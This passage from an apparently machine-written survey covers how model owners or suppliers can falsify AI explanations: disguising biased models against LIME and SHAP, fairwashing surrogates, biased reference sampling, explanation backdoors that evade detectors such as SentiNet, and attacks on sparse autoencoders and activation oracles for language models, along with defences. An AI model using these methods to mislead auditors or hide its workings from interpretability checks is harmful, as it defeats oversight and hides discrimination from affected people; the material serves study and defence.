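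This formula ignores the postcode, but it gives the refused applicant 40 and the average applicant 60, just as f does. Now LIME sends 1,000 altered copies of her application, and the detector recognises 950 of them. The other 50 get their scores from f. If those 50 are a random sample, the coefficients of LIME's linear fit will on average be a 95-to-5 mixture of the two formulas:

postcode: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−3) = −0.15

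debt: 0.95 × (−1.6) + 0.05 × (−0.4) = −1.54

Her postcode's default rate is 4 points above average and her debt is 10 points above average, so LIME appears to show that debt lowered her score by 15.4 points and her postcode lowered it by 0.6. Debt actually lowered it by 4 points and her postcode by 12.

In practice, a missed copy is probably close to the original application, since it passes for real, and LIME gives nearby copies more weight. If each of the 50 missed copies counted four times as much as each of the other 950, f would supply 200 of the 1,150 units of weight, or 17 per cent instead of 5.

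Slack and colleagues tested the attack on the COMPAS criminal-justice records, on crime data for 1,994 American communities and on 1,000 German loan applications. The biased rule used only race in the first two datasets and only sex in the third. The innocent rule used one or two made-up features unrelated to race in the first two, and the loan rate as a percentage of income in the third.

| Data | LIME: innocent feature ranked first | SHAP: race or sex lost first place (one innocent feature) | SHAP: race lost first place (two innocent features) | SHAP attack: decisions that still matched the biased rule |
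|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

Against LIME, the disguised model made the same decision as the biased rule in every test case. Against SHAP, the disguise changed a quarter of the decisions in the crime data, because the model applies the innocent rule whenever the detector mistakes a real person for an artificial input. SHAP's copies are probably harder to detect because they keep some of the original values and take the rest from reference data, while LIME's copies here had random noise in every feature.

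The detector doesn't have to be perfect. On COMPAS, LIME's explanations named race until the detector's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) reached about 0.8, and then LIME failed badly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

Changing LIME's settings did not reveal what the model relied on, nor did changing the number of clusters used to summarise SHAP's reference data. Switching explainers sometimes did, because models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. A regulator might therefore benefit from keeping its choice of explainer secret, although an owner could presumably train a detector on the copies of inputs that LIME and SHAP each make.

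### Making the artificial inputs harder to spot

The obvious defence is to query the model only with inputs that resemble real data. Baniecki and Biecek describe five versions of this defence against Slack and colleagues' attack.

| Repair | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood sampling (SHAP) | Takes replacement values from records similar to the applicant's | Enough real records near each applicant |
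| Focused sampling (LIME and SHAP) | Produces the copies with a trained data generator | A generator whose output passes for real |
| Constrained perturbation (LIME) | Lets the user rule out certain alterations | A user who knows which combinations occur in practice |
| Anomaly detection (LIME and SHAP) | Throws out copies that look unlike real records | Trustworthy real records and a sensible cut-off |
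| Knockoffs (SHAP) | Fills in missing features with synthetic values that preserve the usual relationships between features | An accurate model of those relationships |

Constrained perturbation can also expose the attack, because removing the odd-looking copies changes a disguised model's explanation. The anomaly detector comes from *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), which reports that SHAP is easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's copies are more realistic to begin with. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence and uses Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results as its reference point.

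Baniecki and Biecek report that these repairs worked against the original attack. They mention no test against an owner who adapts, and adapting looks easy. The owner can run the repaired explainer, collect the copies it generates and retrain the detector on them. Retraining would achieve nothing if the copies were indistinguishable from real records, but no generator is perfect, and the owner usually has more real records to learn from than the regulator does.

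The repairs also protect only people who run the explainer themselves. A bank that produces its own letters can leave the repair out.

### The same decisions with different gradients

An explainer that computes gradients sends no artificial inputs for the owner to detect, but the owner can still fake the gradients. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier, there is another that gives the same output on all realistic data but has almost any explanation the owner wants.

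This is possible because real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look like static. Training determines the model's output only on realistic images, but the gradient has a component in every direction, including the many that lead from a realistic image into static. The owner can change the model's slope in those directions without changing its output on any realistic image.

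The theorem guarantees a fake whose mean squared difference from the owner's target is at most d/D, where d is the number of independent directions in which realistic data vary and D is the number of input features. This assumes scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If 784-pixel images of digits varied in 20 independent directions, the limit would be 20/784, or about 0.03. The proof covers the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

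A credit model with four features leaves much less room, but the owner can make room by adding redundant features. Anders and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model has a weight of 0.9 on sex and 0.1 on income. The lender adds the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and then adds this term to the model:

1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax)

The term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now 0.9 for sex, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes sex look irrelevant.

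For neural networks, Anders and colleagues trained a copy f̃ of the original network f to minimise

Σ ‖f(x) − f̃(x)‖² + γ Σ ‖g(f̃, x) − m‖²

where m is the map the owner wants and γ sets the balance. They chose a map in the shape of the number 42. On three image collections, the copy's accuracy differed from the original's by about 0.2 per cent, and its explanations scored around 0.8 for similarity to the 42, where 1 means identical. A single copy fooled three different gradient-based explainers.

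Anders and colleagues repair the explanation by projecting it onto the directions in which real data vary and discarding the rest. In the tax example, this removes the fake weights and leaves sex at 0.9. They also tested the repair against an owner who adapts to it, by training a network specifically to fake the projected explanations. These moved towards the 42 much less than ordinary explanations had. This is better evidence than there is for the sampling repairs, at least for the images tested.

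The repair requires the person checking to estimate how real data vary. For simple images, Anders and colleagues estimated this from each image's nearest neighbours. For the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, they had to train a separate network, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. An owner who supplied the data for this step could perhaps bias the estimate too.

There is a further problem when a sensitive feature moves together with an innocent one. Take the applicants from the earlier example whose postcode default rate can be worked out exactly from their income. For every one of them, this formula gives the same score as f without using the postcode:

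−34 + 2.5 × income − 0.4 × debt + 1 × years in job

In these data, income rises by 3 whenever the default rate falls by 2. Projecting either model's gradient onto that direction gives 1.73 for income and −1.15 for postcode. The bank can no longer fake the explanation, but the regulator gets the same explanation for a model that relies heavily on postcodes and for one that ignores them. Realistic sampling has the same problem, because realistic copies of these applicants never change the postcode without changing the income.

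### A fair-looking surrogate for an unfair model

A bank can also leave its model alone and show people a different one. Surrogates are supposed to imitate the explained model, but many different surrogates imitate it about equally well, and some look much fairer than others. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, who gave the practice its name, wrote a program called LaundryML that searches for them. Its surrogates are short lists of if-then rules, and it looks for those that minimise

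(1 − β) × disagreement with f + β × unfairness + λK

Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, K is the number of rules, and β and λ set the balance between the terms. The owner can then pick the most convenient of the resulting lists.

Fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate agrees with f, is the usual check on a surrogate, but it gives little protection against one that hides discrimination. Suppose a bank approves 60 per cent of 800 applicants from a majority group and 40 per cent of 200 from a minority. A surrogate that copies every decision, except that it approves 40 of the minority applicants the bank refused, shows no gap in approval rates and still agrees with the bank's model 96 per cent of the time.

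Aïvodji and colleagues imagined a group of people who sue over their treatment and demand an explanation. On census records, f had an unfairness of 0.13 for this group, while the best surrogate had an unfairness of 0.058 and agreed with f on 90.8 per cent of decisions. On COMPAS, unfairness was 0.17 for f and 0.080 for the surrogate, but the two agreed on only 74.8 per cent of decisions, a rate low enough that it ought to make a reader suspicious.

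Explaining one decision at a time was easier, because a surrogate had to match f's decision only for the person who complained. The test covered 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected and for whom similar people in the data showed a gap between the sexes. For each woman, LaundryML found a surrogate that also rejected her but showed no gap among similar people.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with more kinds of model and four measures of unfairness. The table shows the fidelity of logistic-regression surrogates that appeared at most half as unfair as the model they explained.

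| Data | Gap in the original models' positive predictions | Fidelity of the surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.16–0.17 | Over 92% |
| Bank marketing | 0.09–0.10 | Over 96% |
| COMPAS | 0.24–0.28 | Over 81% |
| Credit-card default | 0.02–0.03 | Over 90% |

The credit-card result is less impressive than it looks because there was hardly any gap to hide. COMPAS had the largest gap, and hiding half of it reduced fidelity the most.

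Regulators mostly can't catch a tailored surrogate by testing it on people the owner didn't have in mind, because the surrogates achieved a similar balance of fidelity and apparent fairness on new people. The surrogates often matched other models too. In one census example, a surrogate made for a neural network agreed with it 95 per cent of the time, and with three other types of model 93 to 95 per cent of the time. A bank could therefore update its model and keep using the same misleading surrogate. The surrogates probably transfer because models trained on the same records make mostly the same decisions.

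A better check is to compute the range of unfairness among all surrogates with a given fidelity, as Aïvodji and colleagues did. If even the fairest of them is about as unfair as f, the owner can't use a surrogate with that fidelity to make f look much fairer. If the range is wide, as it was for the census data, the owner could be choosing a surrogate that makes f look fairer than it is. The calculation needs f's real decisions on a representative group of people, and it measures how much fairwashing is possible but can't show whether any took place.

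Aïvodji and colleagues also suggest that fairwashed surrogates may fit some subgroups badly. In the example with 1,000 applicants, fidelity is 100 per cent for the majority and 80 per cent for the minority, so reporting fidelity separately for each group would expose the bank's fairwashing. A bank that expected this check could spread the surrogate's errors across both groups, which would somewhat lower overall fidelity. They leave detecting such patterns to future work.

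### Choosing whom to compare people with

An owner who picks SHAP's reference data can change the explanation without changing the model or the software. The bank can hide the role of the refused applicant's postcode by comparing her only with people from similar postcodes, but a regulator could notice that this group's mean score is 48 instead of 60. To avoid that, the bank could choose people from those postcodes whose incomes average 64. Their mean score is 60, and SHAP now attributes 15 points of the applicant's shortfall to income, 4 to debt, 1 to time in the job and none to postcode.

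Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, automated this for audits of whole groups. In their scenario, an auditor has the model's outputs for everyone and can see that one group does worse. The company replies that legitimate features explain the gap. To check this, the auditor runs SHAP on samples of records from both groups, and for privacy reasons the company selects the samples.

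The company draws the disadvantaged group's sample honestly and cheats on the comparison group. In essence, it gives each person j in that group a weight ωⱼ, so as to minimise

|Σ ωⱼ φⱼ| + λ W(ω)

and then samples people according to their weights. Here φⱼ is the score that the sensitive feature gets when person j alone serves as the reference. W(ω) measures how far the weighting shifts the distribution of the model's outputs, and λ sets the balance. The company runs the auditor's own statistical tests in advance and rejects any weighting that they would catch 10 per cent of the time or more.

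With samples of 200, the attack typically cut the sensitive feature's score by about 90 per cent on COMPAS and the bank-marketing data, and by about half on the census and crime data. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the attack. Anyone who ran the standard SHAP software on the company's samples would get the same false result.

Baniecki and Biecek had already attacked SHAP's reference data with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines records and keeps the versions that work best. Laberge and colleagues found that their tests systematically detected this attack, because the algorithm can produce unrealistic records and its objective does not keep the altered data close to the original. Their own method only selects from real people's records, so every record is genuine.

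The tests compared model outputs, not the people's characteristics. In the bank's example, an auditor who looked at the reference group's incomes and postcodes would see the problem at once. The stronger remedy is for the auditor to draw the sample, which requires a complete and accurate list of records. Laberge and colleagues also note that their attack hides only one sensitive feature at a time, apart from a preliminary extension. They add that it applies to the common form of SHAP, which replaces features while ignoring how they are related.

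### Misleading people without an attack

A bank may not need any of these techniques. Bordt and colleagues argue that a provider can avoid an awkward explanation through the ordinary choices involved in explaining a model, and they point to four of these choices.

- **Method.** Four respectable explainers, applied to the same prediction by the same model, disagreed about which features mattered most.
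- **Settings.** LIME's results depend on how many copies it makes and how quickly their weight falls with distance.
- **Model.** On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. A bank could train several equally accurate models and keep the one with the most convenient explanations.
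- **Reference data.** In a toy example with two groups of people, comparing someone with their own group instead of with everybody moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

The problem also affects counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned 10,000 euros more". Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person in the German loan data.

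*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) compares explanations for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. According to one algorithm's explanation, the applicant would have been approved with a bank account. Another algorithm changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. The lender could get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. DiCE, a popular program, lets the provider list which features an explanation may mention. If the list omits sex and race, the explanations will never reveal discrimination based on them.

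Some explainers give different results each time they run, so the provider can also rerun one until it produces an explanation the provider likes. If LIME left the postcode out of its top three reasons on one run in ten, a bank that ran it 20 times would have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one explanation without the postcode. Goethals and colleagues stress that explanations chosen in these ways remain technically correct. They add that hiding discrimination is only one possible motive. A lender might give useful advice to applicants it likes and useless advice to the rest, or recommend whichever change earns it the most money.

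Bordt and colleagues argue that checking whether an explanation matches the model requires permission to query the model, and that an examiner with that permission should ignore the explanations and test the model directly. This is clearly right for the bank's formula, because the examiner can change the refused applicant's postcode and see how her score changes without using an explainer. It is less helpful for the applicant, who can't run such tests, and an examiner facing hundreds of features might still want an explanation to suggest which ones to test.

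They also argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. That seems correct, since a SHAP score, for instance, explains a decision only relative to a particular comparison. But the score can still be wrong for that comparison, and an applicant whose letter omits whom the bank compared her with is missing information she needs.

Goethals and colleagues want governments to decide which explainer providers should use in each situation, and independent auditors to check the providers. Until then, they would require providers to disclose their method and settings. Disclosure would make it harder to switch methods between applicants, and publishing the random seed would stop a provider from quietly rerunning LIME. Neither rule would prevent the bank from choosing among equally accurate models before explaining anything.

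### What follows for amortised explainers

None of these experiments attacked an amortised explainer, so what follows is inference. An owner who trains the explainer g has an easier job than Slack and colleagues did, because it needs no detector inside f. It can compute SHAP values for its training data, add each applicant's postcode score to the debt score, set the postcode score to zero and train g on the result. The refused applicant would then see −16 for debt, −3 for income and −1 for time in the job. These still add up to the 20 points that separate her from the average, so checking the total would not reveal the change. An applicant with exactly average debt and a bad postcode would also lose 12 points for debt, which might reveal it.

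Even an honest third party could unknowingly train g to give false explanations. If FastSHAP fills in missing features as KernelSHAP does, a detector in f could spot the training queries and have f answer them with the innocent rule. The bank would need to do this only during training, and every later explanation would be false. Biased reference data would have the same lasting effect.

An amortised explainer normally gives the same output each time, so the bank can't rerun it until it likes the answer for a particular applicant. The bank could still train 20 explainers from different starting points and deploy the most flattering one. An auditor with access to f could compare some of g's explanations with slowly computed SHAP values, using reference data the auditor chose. That would expose scores that the bank had moved from postcode to debt. But if f contained a detector, the slowly computed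 values would be false as well.

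## Can false explanations be planted during training?

A bank that wants to explain its decisions honestly might still hire a contractor to train f, buy some of its training data or download a ready-made explainer. Any of these suppliers could plant false explanations that appear only when an input contains a trigger the supplier chose.

A backdoor suits an attacker who wants to falsify explanations in bulk. Noppel found that without a backdoor, altering ten images to forge their Grad-CAM maps took about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. An attacker who plants a backdoor does the hard work once, during training, and then only has to add the trigger to each image.

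### Tying an explanation to a trigger

Viering and colleagues took a first step in 2019 by building a network whose Grad-CAM map changed when a particular pattern appeared in the image. According to Noppel, they added a channel to the network's last convolutional layer, so a buyer who checked the architecture could have noticed the change. The attack in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* changes only the parameter values.

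The attacker starts with a well-trained network, adds the trigger to copies of some training images, and continues training on the originals and the copies together. The loss for each image x is

(1 − λ) × prediction loss(f(x), y) + λ × d(g(f, x), r)

where y is the label the attacker wants, r is the explanation the attacker wants, d measures the difference between two explanations and λ sets the balance. For images without the trigger, y is the correct label and r is the explanation the network gave before the attack, so the network goes on behaving normally. The attack has three versions, which differ in what they ask for when the trigger is present.

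| Version | Label y | Explanation r | Type in Noppel's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced explanation | The correct one | One the attacker chose | Prediction-preserving |
| Red herring | One the attacker chose | One the attacker chose | Dual |
| Full disguise | One the attacker chose | The original network's explanation of the same image without the trigger | Explanation-preserving |

Noppel tested all three on CIFAR-10 photographs. The trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6 per cent of the image. The explainers were the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights the network's activations by relevance scores passed back from the output. The ranges in the table cover the three explainers. For both the forced explanation and the red herring, the map showed a square.

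| Version | Accuracy without the trigger | Effect of the trigger on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 91.9% | – |
| Forced explanation | 91.3–91.7% | 81.6–89.3% still correct |
| Red herring | 91.7% | 100% switched to the attacker's class |
| Full disguise | 90.9–91.6% | 99.8–100% switched to the attacker's class |

The backdoor reduced clean accuracy by at most one percentage point, which is too little to alarm a buyer who had no clean copy for comparison. One network could also hold four triggers at once, each with its own false map. The plain gradient was the hardest explainer to control because its maps consist of scattered bright dots, which were hard to turn into large solid shapes through training. Under full disguise, its maps differed from the intended ones about five times as much as the other two explainers' maps did, although Noppel judged that they still looked very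 similar.

The attack also worked on data other than images. Noppel trained an Android malware detector on part of a collection of 129,728 apps. The trigger was ten rare web addresses, chosen because a malware author can add addresses to an app without breaking it. With the trigger added, the detector classified every malicious app as harmless, and 99.9 per cent of the top ten features in its explanations came from the attacker's list of features common in harmless apps.

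This backdoor was easier to notice. The detector's F1 score on apps without the trigger barely moved, from 0.679 to 0.672, but only because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. The share of its alarms that were correct fell from 66 to 57 per cent, while the share of malware it caught rose from 70 to 81 per cent. An analyst who tracked false alarms might have become suspicious.

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* points out that full disguise would make no sense here, because the detector would call an app harmless while its explanation listed malicious features. Likewise, a loan approval accompanied by the reasons for a refusal would look odd, so a dishonest broker would do better with a red herring.

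### Hiding a backdoor from the tools that look for it

Some detectors, such as SentiNet, look for an ordinary backdoor's trigger in the explanation. SentiNet uses Grad-CAM to find the most influential region of an image, cuts it out and pastes it onto clean images. If the patch changes the model's predictions for those images too, it is probably a trigger.

Full disguise defeats SentiNet at the first step. The loss trains the network to produce the same explanation with the trigger as without it, so SentiNet cuts out a harmless region, such as a dog's head. Noppel measured an overlap between the trigger and the region SentiNet selected of 0.71 for an ordinary backdoor and 0.01 or less under full disguise. A classifier trained on SentiNet's measurements distinguished triggered images from clean ones with at least 99 per cent accuracy for the ordinary backdoor and at most 65 per cent for the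 disguised one, where chance is 50 per cent.

Februus, another defence, erases the highlighted region and paints in a plausible replacement. It cut the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100 to 6.3 per cent, but the disguised backdoor still succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time.

An explanation can miss a backdoor even when the explainer computes it correctly. Suppose the contractor makes the bank's model add 20 points whenever an income ends in 777 euros. The refused applicant reports 34,777 euros, and her score rises from 40.4 to 60.4. Incomes come in whole euros, so the contractor can keep the bonus constant for a fraction of a euro on either side of 34,777. The gradient there is then still 0.5, −0.4, 1 and −3, as it is for everyone else. SHAP replaces her income with incomes from the reference data, which don't end in 777, so it attributes about 17 points to her income. A second explainer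 would therefore expose this backdoor, unless the contractor had prepared for it too.

### Planting false explanations through data alone

All of these attacks need control of the training process, but two later attacks show that supplying training data can be enough.

Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, attacked LIME by exploiting the difference between a model's scores and its decisions. LIME fits its surrogate to the scores, while buyers often judge a model by its decisions. The bank refuses everyone below 50, so a contractor could give refused applicants the score

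45 − 0.5 × debt

and leave approved applicants' scores alone. Every decision would stay the same. If the model also refused all of LIME's altered copies of an application, the surrogate would fit them perfectly with a weight of −0.5 on debt and zero on everything else, including the postcode. A bank that checked how well the scores predicted repayment would probably notice, but one that checked only the decisions would not.

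An attack that uses the gap between a model's scores and its decisions doesn't need the detector for artificial inputs that Slack and colleagues' disguised model relied on. Hegde and colleagues used this gap to make explanations uninformative, hide unfairness and plant a trigger. Noppel reports that an attacker can do the same by poisoning the training data, without any access to the model. The attacker adds examples altered the way LIME alters inputs, and labels them so that the model learns the desired scores.

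In Noppel's second data-only attack, the attacker plants an ordinary backdoor by adding the trigger to copies of 1 per cent of the training images and giving those copies the wrong label. When using the backdoor, the attacker also makes faint changes to the image outside the trigger to forge the explanation. According to Noppel, this works about as well as the full backdoor, and the attacker can choose a different false explanation for each image. However, the attacker must know the finished model's parameters.

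### When the explainer is trained too

There seem to be no published experiments that poison the training of an amortised explainer or a graph explainer, or that tamper with a released one. Work on graphs has mostly used explainers as a tool for studying attacks. *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2021), for example, uses them to examine how the position of an ordinary backdoor trigger affects its success. How an attack on the explainer's own training would work therefore has to be inferred, and the answer depends on what the attacker can access.

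**The inputs.** An attacker who supplies only the applicants' records cannot teach g a wrong answer about any of them, because the bank computes the target explanations itself. But the attacker can choose which records to leave out. In the earlier example, g learned by accident to compute the postcode's score from income alone. A data supplier could cause the same fault deliberately by supplying only those genuine records that fit the pattern, and every record and target would pass inspection.

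**The target explanations.** Some amortised explainers learn to imitate explanations that a slower method computed in advance. A network trained on squared error learns roughly the average of the targets for similar inputs. If one in ten applicants like the refused one had a false postcode score of 0 instead of −12, g would learn about −10.8, which hides very little of the postcode's effect. A trigger makes the same number of false targets far more effective. If they all belonged to applicants whose incomes end in 777, g could learn 0 for those applicants and −12 for everyone else.

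FastSHAP has no stored targets to poison. As *Don't be fooled* sets out, it minimises the average of

[v(x, S) − v(∅) − Σ gᵢ(x)]²

where the sum runs over the features in a randomly chosen set S, and v(x, S) is the output of a surrogate network that makes predictions with only those features visible. The surrogate is one more trained model that somebody could tamper with. If it ignored the postcode, FastSHAP would learn to give the postcode a score of zero, even though f, the applicants' records and FastSHAP's own code were all sound.

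An attacker who alters an explainer's published weights has the easiest job. Noppel's loss has to preserve the model's predictions while changing the explanations. An attacker who retrains only the explainer g can drop the prediction term and minimise the squared difference between g(x) and the desired explanation r. The bank's tests of f would not detect the attack, because f has not changed. Most amortised explainers describe one particular model, so a bank would normally download one only along with that model. A general-purpose explainer such as ExplainerPFN is a more attractive target, since one altered file could mislead everyone who used it. Sparse autoencoders and activation verbalisers are also trained networks, so in principle they could be attacked in the same ways.

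An attacker might not need to tamper with g. Suppose the contractor adds the 777 bonus to f after the bank has trained g on the original f. Since g no longer queries f, it would give the applicant scores that add up to −19.6, although f now places her 0.4 points above average. A bank that checked the total would find the 20-point gap. But if its explainer automatically rescaled the scores to give the right total, the check would not reveal the problem.

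### Removing a planted explanation

The defences Noppel tried against explanation backdoors mostly failed. Adding noise to the images ruined the model's accuracy long before it disabled the trigger. Averaging the gradient over 50 noisy copies of each image weakened the attack slightly, but including the averaging in the attacker's training restored the full effect.

Using several explainers helped more. A backdoor trained against the plain gradient did not carry over to Grad-CAM or Relevance-CAM, although those two partly shared a weakness. But Noppel also trained one model to fool all three. The forced-explanation version was still 91 per cent accurate on clean images.

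The main attempt to remove the backdoor from the model's parameters comes from Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*. It concerns batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales the activations z in each channel:

output = γ × (z − mean) / spread + β

The network learns γ and β during training and also stores a typical mean and spread. Kadir and colleagues compared 36 backdoored networks with their originals and concluded that γ and β help to carry the attack and keep the rest of the network from changing much. Their defence requires no retraining. It discards γ, β and the stored mean and spread, then computes a new mean and spread from the images being explained.

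The table shows how often the trigger still produced the attacker's class after this repair, on CIFAR-10 and on a set of traffic signs. Before the repair, the rate was 100 per cent in every case.

| Explainer the backdoor targeted | CIFAR-10, red herring | CIFAR-10, full disguise | Traffic signs, red herring | Traffic signs, full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4% | 3% | 0% | 57% |
| Grad-CAM | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
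| Relevance-CAM | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

These are good results for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. For the gradient under full disguise, even the 3 per cent makes the defence look better than it was. The repaired network classified only 41 per cent of the triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the trigger still caused many errors even though it no longer produced the class the attacker wanted.

The repair works best on more than five images at a time, which is a drawback for anyone who explains decisions one by one. It also does not protect networks without batch normalisation, and Kadir and colleagues showed that attackers can plant backdoors in those too. They argue that an attacker who avoided γ and β in a network that has them would lose accuracy on clean images and so risk discovery. Noppel considers it an open question whether the defence would work against an attacker who expected it.

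In 2026, Noppel knew of no other way to clean a model of manipulated explanations, and no way to screen training data for them. Defences against ordinary backdoors might help. Fine-pruning, for example, alternates between removing parts of the network and retraining it on data known to be clean. But it assumes that a few neurons respond strongly to the trigger, and nobody knows whether that is true of explanation backdoors.

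Ordinary supply-chain checks would stop some of these attacks. A digital signature or published checksum protects against tampering on a download site, but not against a dishonest publisher. Training g in-house removes the risk of altered weights, but the data could still be poisoned. If the bank buys target explanations, it can recompute a random sample. If 1 per cent of the targets were falsified, checking 300 would find at least one false explanation about 95 per cent of the time.

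Testing a finished explainer in the same way before use is much less effective, because ordinary test applications rarely contain the trigger. It makes more sense to check the letters the bank actually sends. If a broker used the trigger 200 times and the bank recomputed the explanations for a random 1 per cent of its letters with a slow method, there would be an 87 per cent chance that the sample included at least one of those 200 cases. This check works only if the attacker has not also prepared f to fool the slow method.

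## Can models that describe a network's internal activity be trusted?

An auditor who doubts an attribution can test it by changing the input. Descriptions of a network's activations are harder to check because nobody has an independent record of what the activations mean. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads the whole application, including the covering letter. An explainer takes the activations at the last word of the letter and outputs "applicant with heavy debts". The description may be right, it may be wrong by accident, or someone may have deliberately caused the explainer to produce it.

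### Concept vectors

The simplest explainers of this kind learn a single direction. Kim and colleagues introduced one called TCAV in 2018, to measure how far an image classifier relies on a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes. The user collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs, records the classifier's activations for both at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction in which its "striped" score rises fastest is the concept vector v. For each photograph of a zebra, TCAV then computes

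∇ₕ f(h) · v

which is the rate at which the "zebra" output rises as the activations h move towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive.

Whoever supplies the concept examples can influence v. In 2021, Brown and Kvinge showed that carefully altered examples could make stripes look unimportant for recognising zebras, or polka dots look important, without any change to the classifier or the zebra photographs. A small tilt in v can be enough, because the score depends only on whether the output rises or falls along v, not on how much. If the zebra output rises with the first of two activations and does not depend on the second, changing v from (0.1, 0.99) to (−0.1, 0.99) lowers the score from 100 per cent to 0. As with SHAP's reference data, auditors can guard against this by supplying their own examples.

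### Sparse autoencoders

TCAV can only test concepts that the user has thought of. A sparse autoencoder finds its own candidates. It turns an activation h into a much longer list of units z, and then turns the list back into an estimate ĥ of the activation:

z = φ(W h + b)

ĥ = V z + c

Here φ sets negative values to zero, and W, b, V and c are learned. In the standard version, which Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, describes in words, training minimises

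‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity so that most units stay at zero for any given input. Some newer versions keep only the k largest values instead of using a penalty. People, or other language models, then label each unit by looking at the texts that activate it most.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Li, Srinivas and colleagues, a different group from the one behind the graph attacks, tested how easily an attacker can change which units are active. They used published autoencoders for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3 8B. For each of four datasets, they took 200 pairs of short, unrelated texts, such as a harmful request and a harmless one. The attacker could replace or add one token (a word or part of a word), chosen by following gradients through both the language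 model and the autoencoder.

The main results come from an autoencoder with 131,000 units on Gemma 2 9B. When the attacker only tried to disrupt the list of active units, 20 to 30 per cent of the original list remained. When the attacker tried to make the list resemble that of the unrelated text, the overlap nearly doubled from below 30 per cent. Li and colleagues also targeted single units and could flip over 60 per cent of those they chose, or about 90 per cent when the aim was to switch a unit off. The attack consistently failed to switch on the units with the lowest values, probably because many of those never respond to anything. These figures are averages over every position where the token could go, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better.

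To test whether the attack changed the language model itself, Li and colleagues trained probes, simple linear classifiers that each read one broad property from the activations, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attack, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and in most cases less than 2 points more often. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack does not substantially alter the model's internal representations. I would draw a narrower conclusion, because a probe for harmfulness can keep working while the activations change in many other ways, and swapping a word in a fifteen-word request may well change what the model represents.

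Li and colleagues avoided that difficulty in a second test by replacing one word with a synonym, which should hardly change the meaning. Only 66 to 73 per cent of the active units stayed the same, but synonyms never switched off the strongly active units the researchers were tracking. Without an attacker, then, a few strong units are a more stable guide than the full list.

The encoder can be less stable than the network because it converts continuous values into a list of concepts. Suppose three units have raw values of 5.00, 2.01 and 2.00, and the encoder keeps the two largest. Raising the last value by 0.02 replaces the second unit with the third, so half the reported concepts change. This is the same problem as with max(x₁, x₂), but with far more units near the cut-off. The training objective doesn't discourage this instability, since two different sets of units can reconstruct almost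 the same activation.

Even a stable unit can give a misleading picture of how a model works. Munigety studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Fifteen units in an autoencoder each responded strongly to a particular name. The model still got 98 per cent of the prompts right with all fifteen switched off, although their labels would suggest that it relied on them. When Munigety changed the wording or the names, the units often responded as before, but their effect on the model's answer weakened.

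### Oracles trained on questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the explained language model and insert activations from the original into it. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the oracle's own activation r becomes

r + ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

where h is the activation to be explained. The oracle therefore receives the direction of h but not its length.

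Training uses about a million examples with known answers. In some, the question is about the assistant's tone in a conversation where the model was told to behave in a certain way, for instance like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the task is to give the words just before or after the stretch of text that produced the activations.

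All these answers are facts about a text, so an oracle might get them right by recovering the text, without learning anything about what the model itself knows. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles on information that appears in no prompt. In one test, researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, models had learned invented biographies, and the oracle received activations only from a sentence containing the person's name. Oracles for three open models gave the right detail about 14 per cent of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35 per cent of the time. The open models answered over 80 per cent of such questions correctly when asked directly.

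These results show that oracles can read something beyond the text, but they still give many wrong answers. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low.

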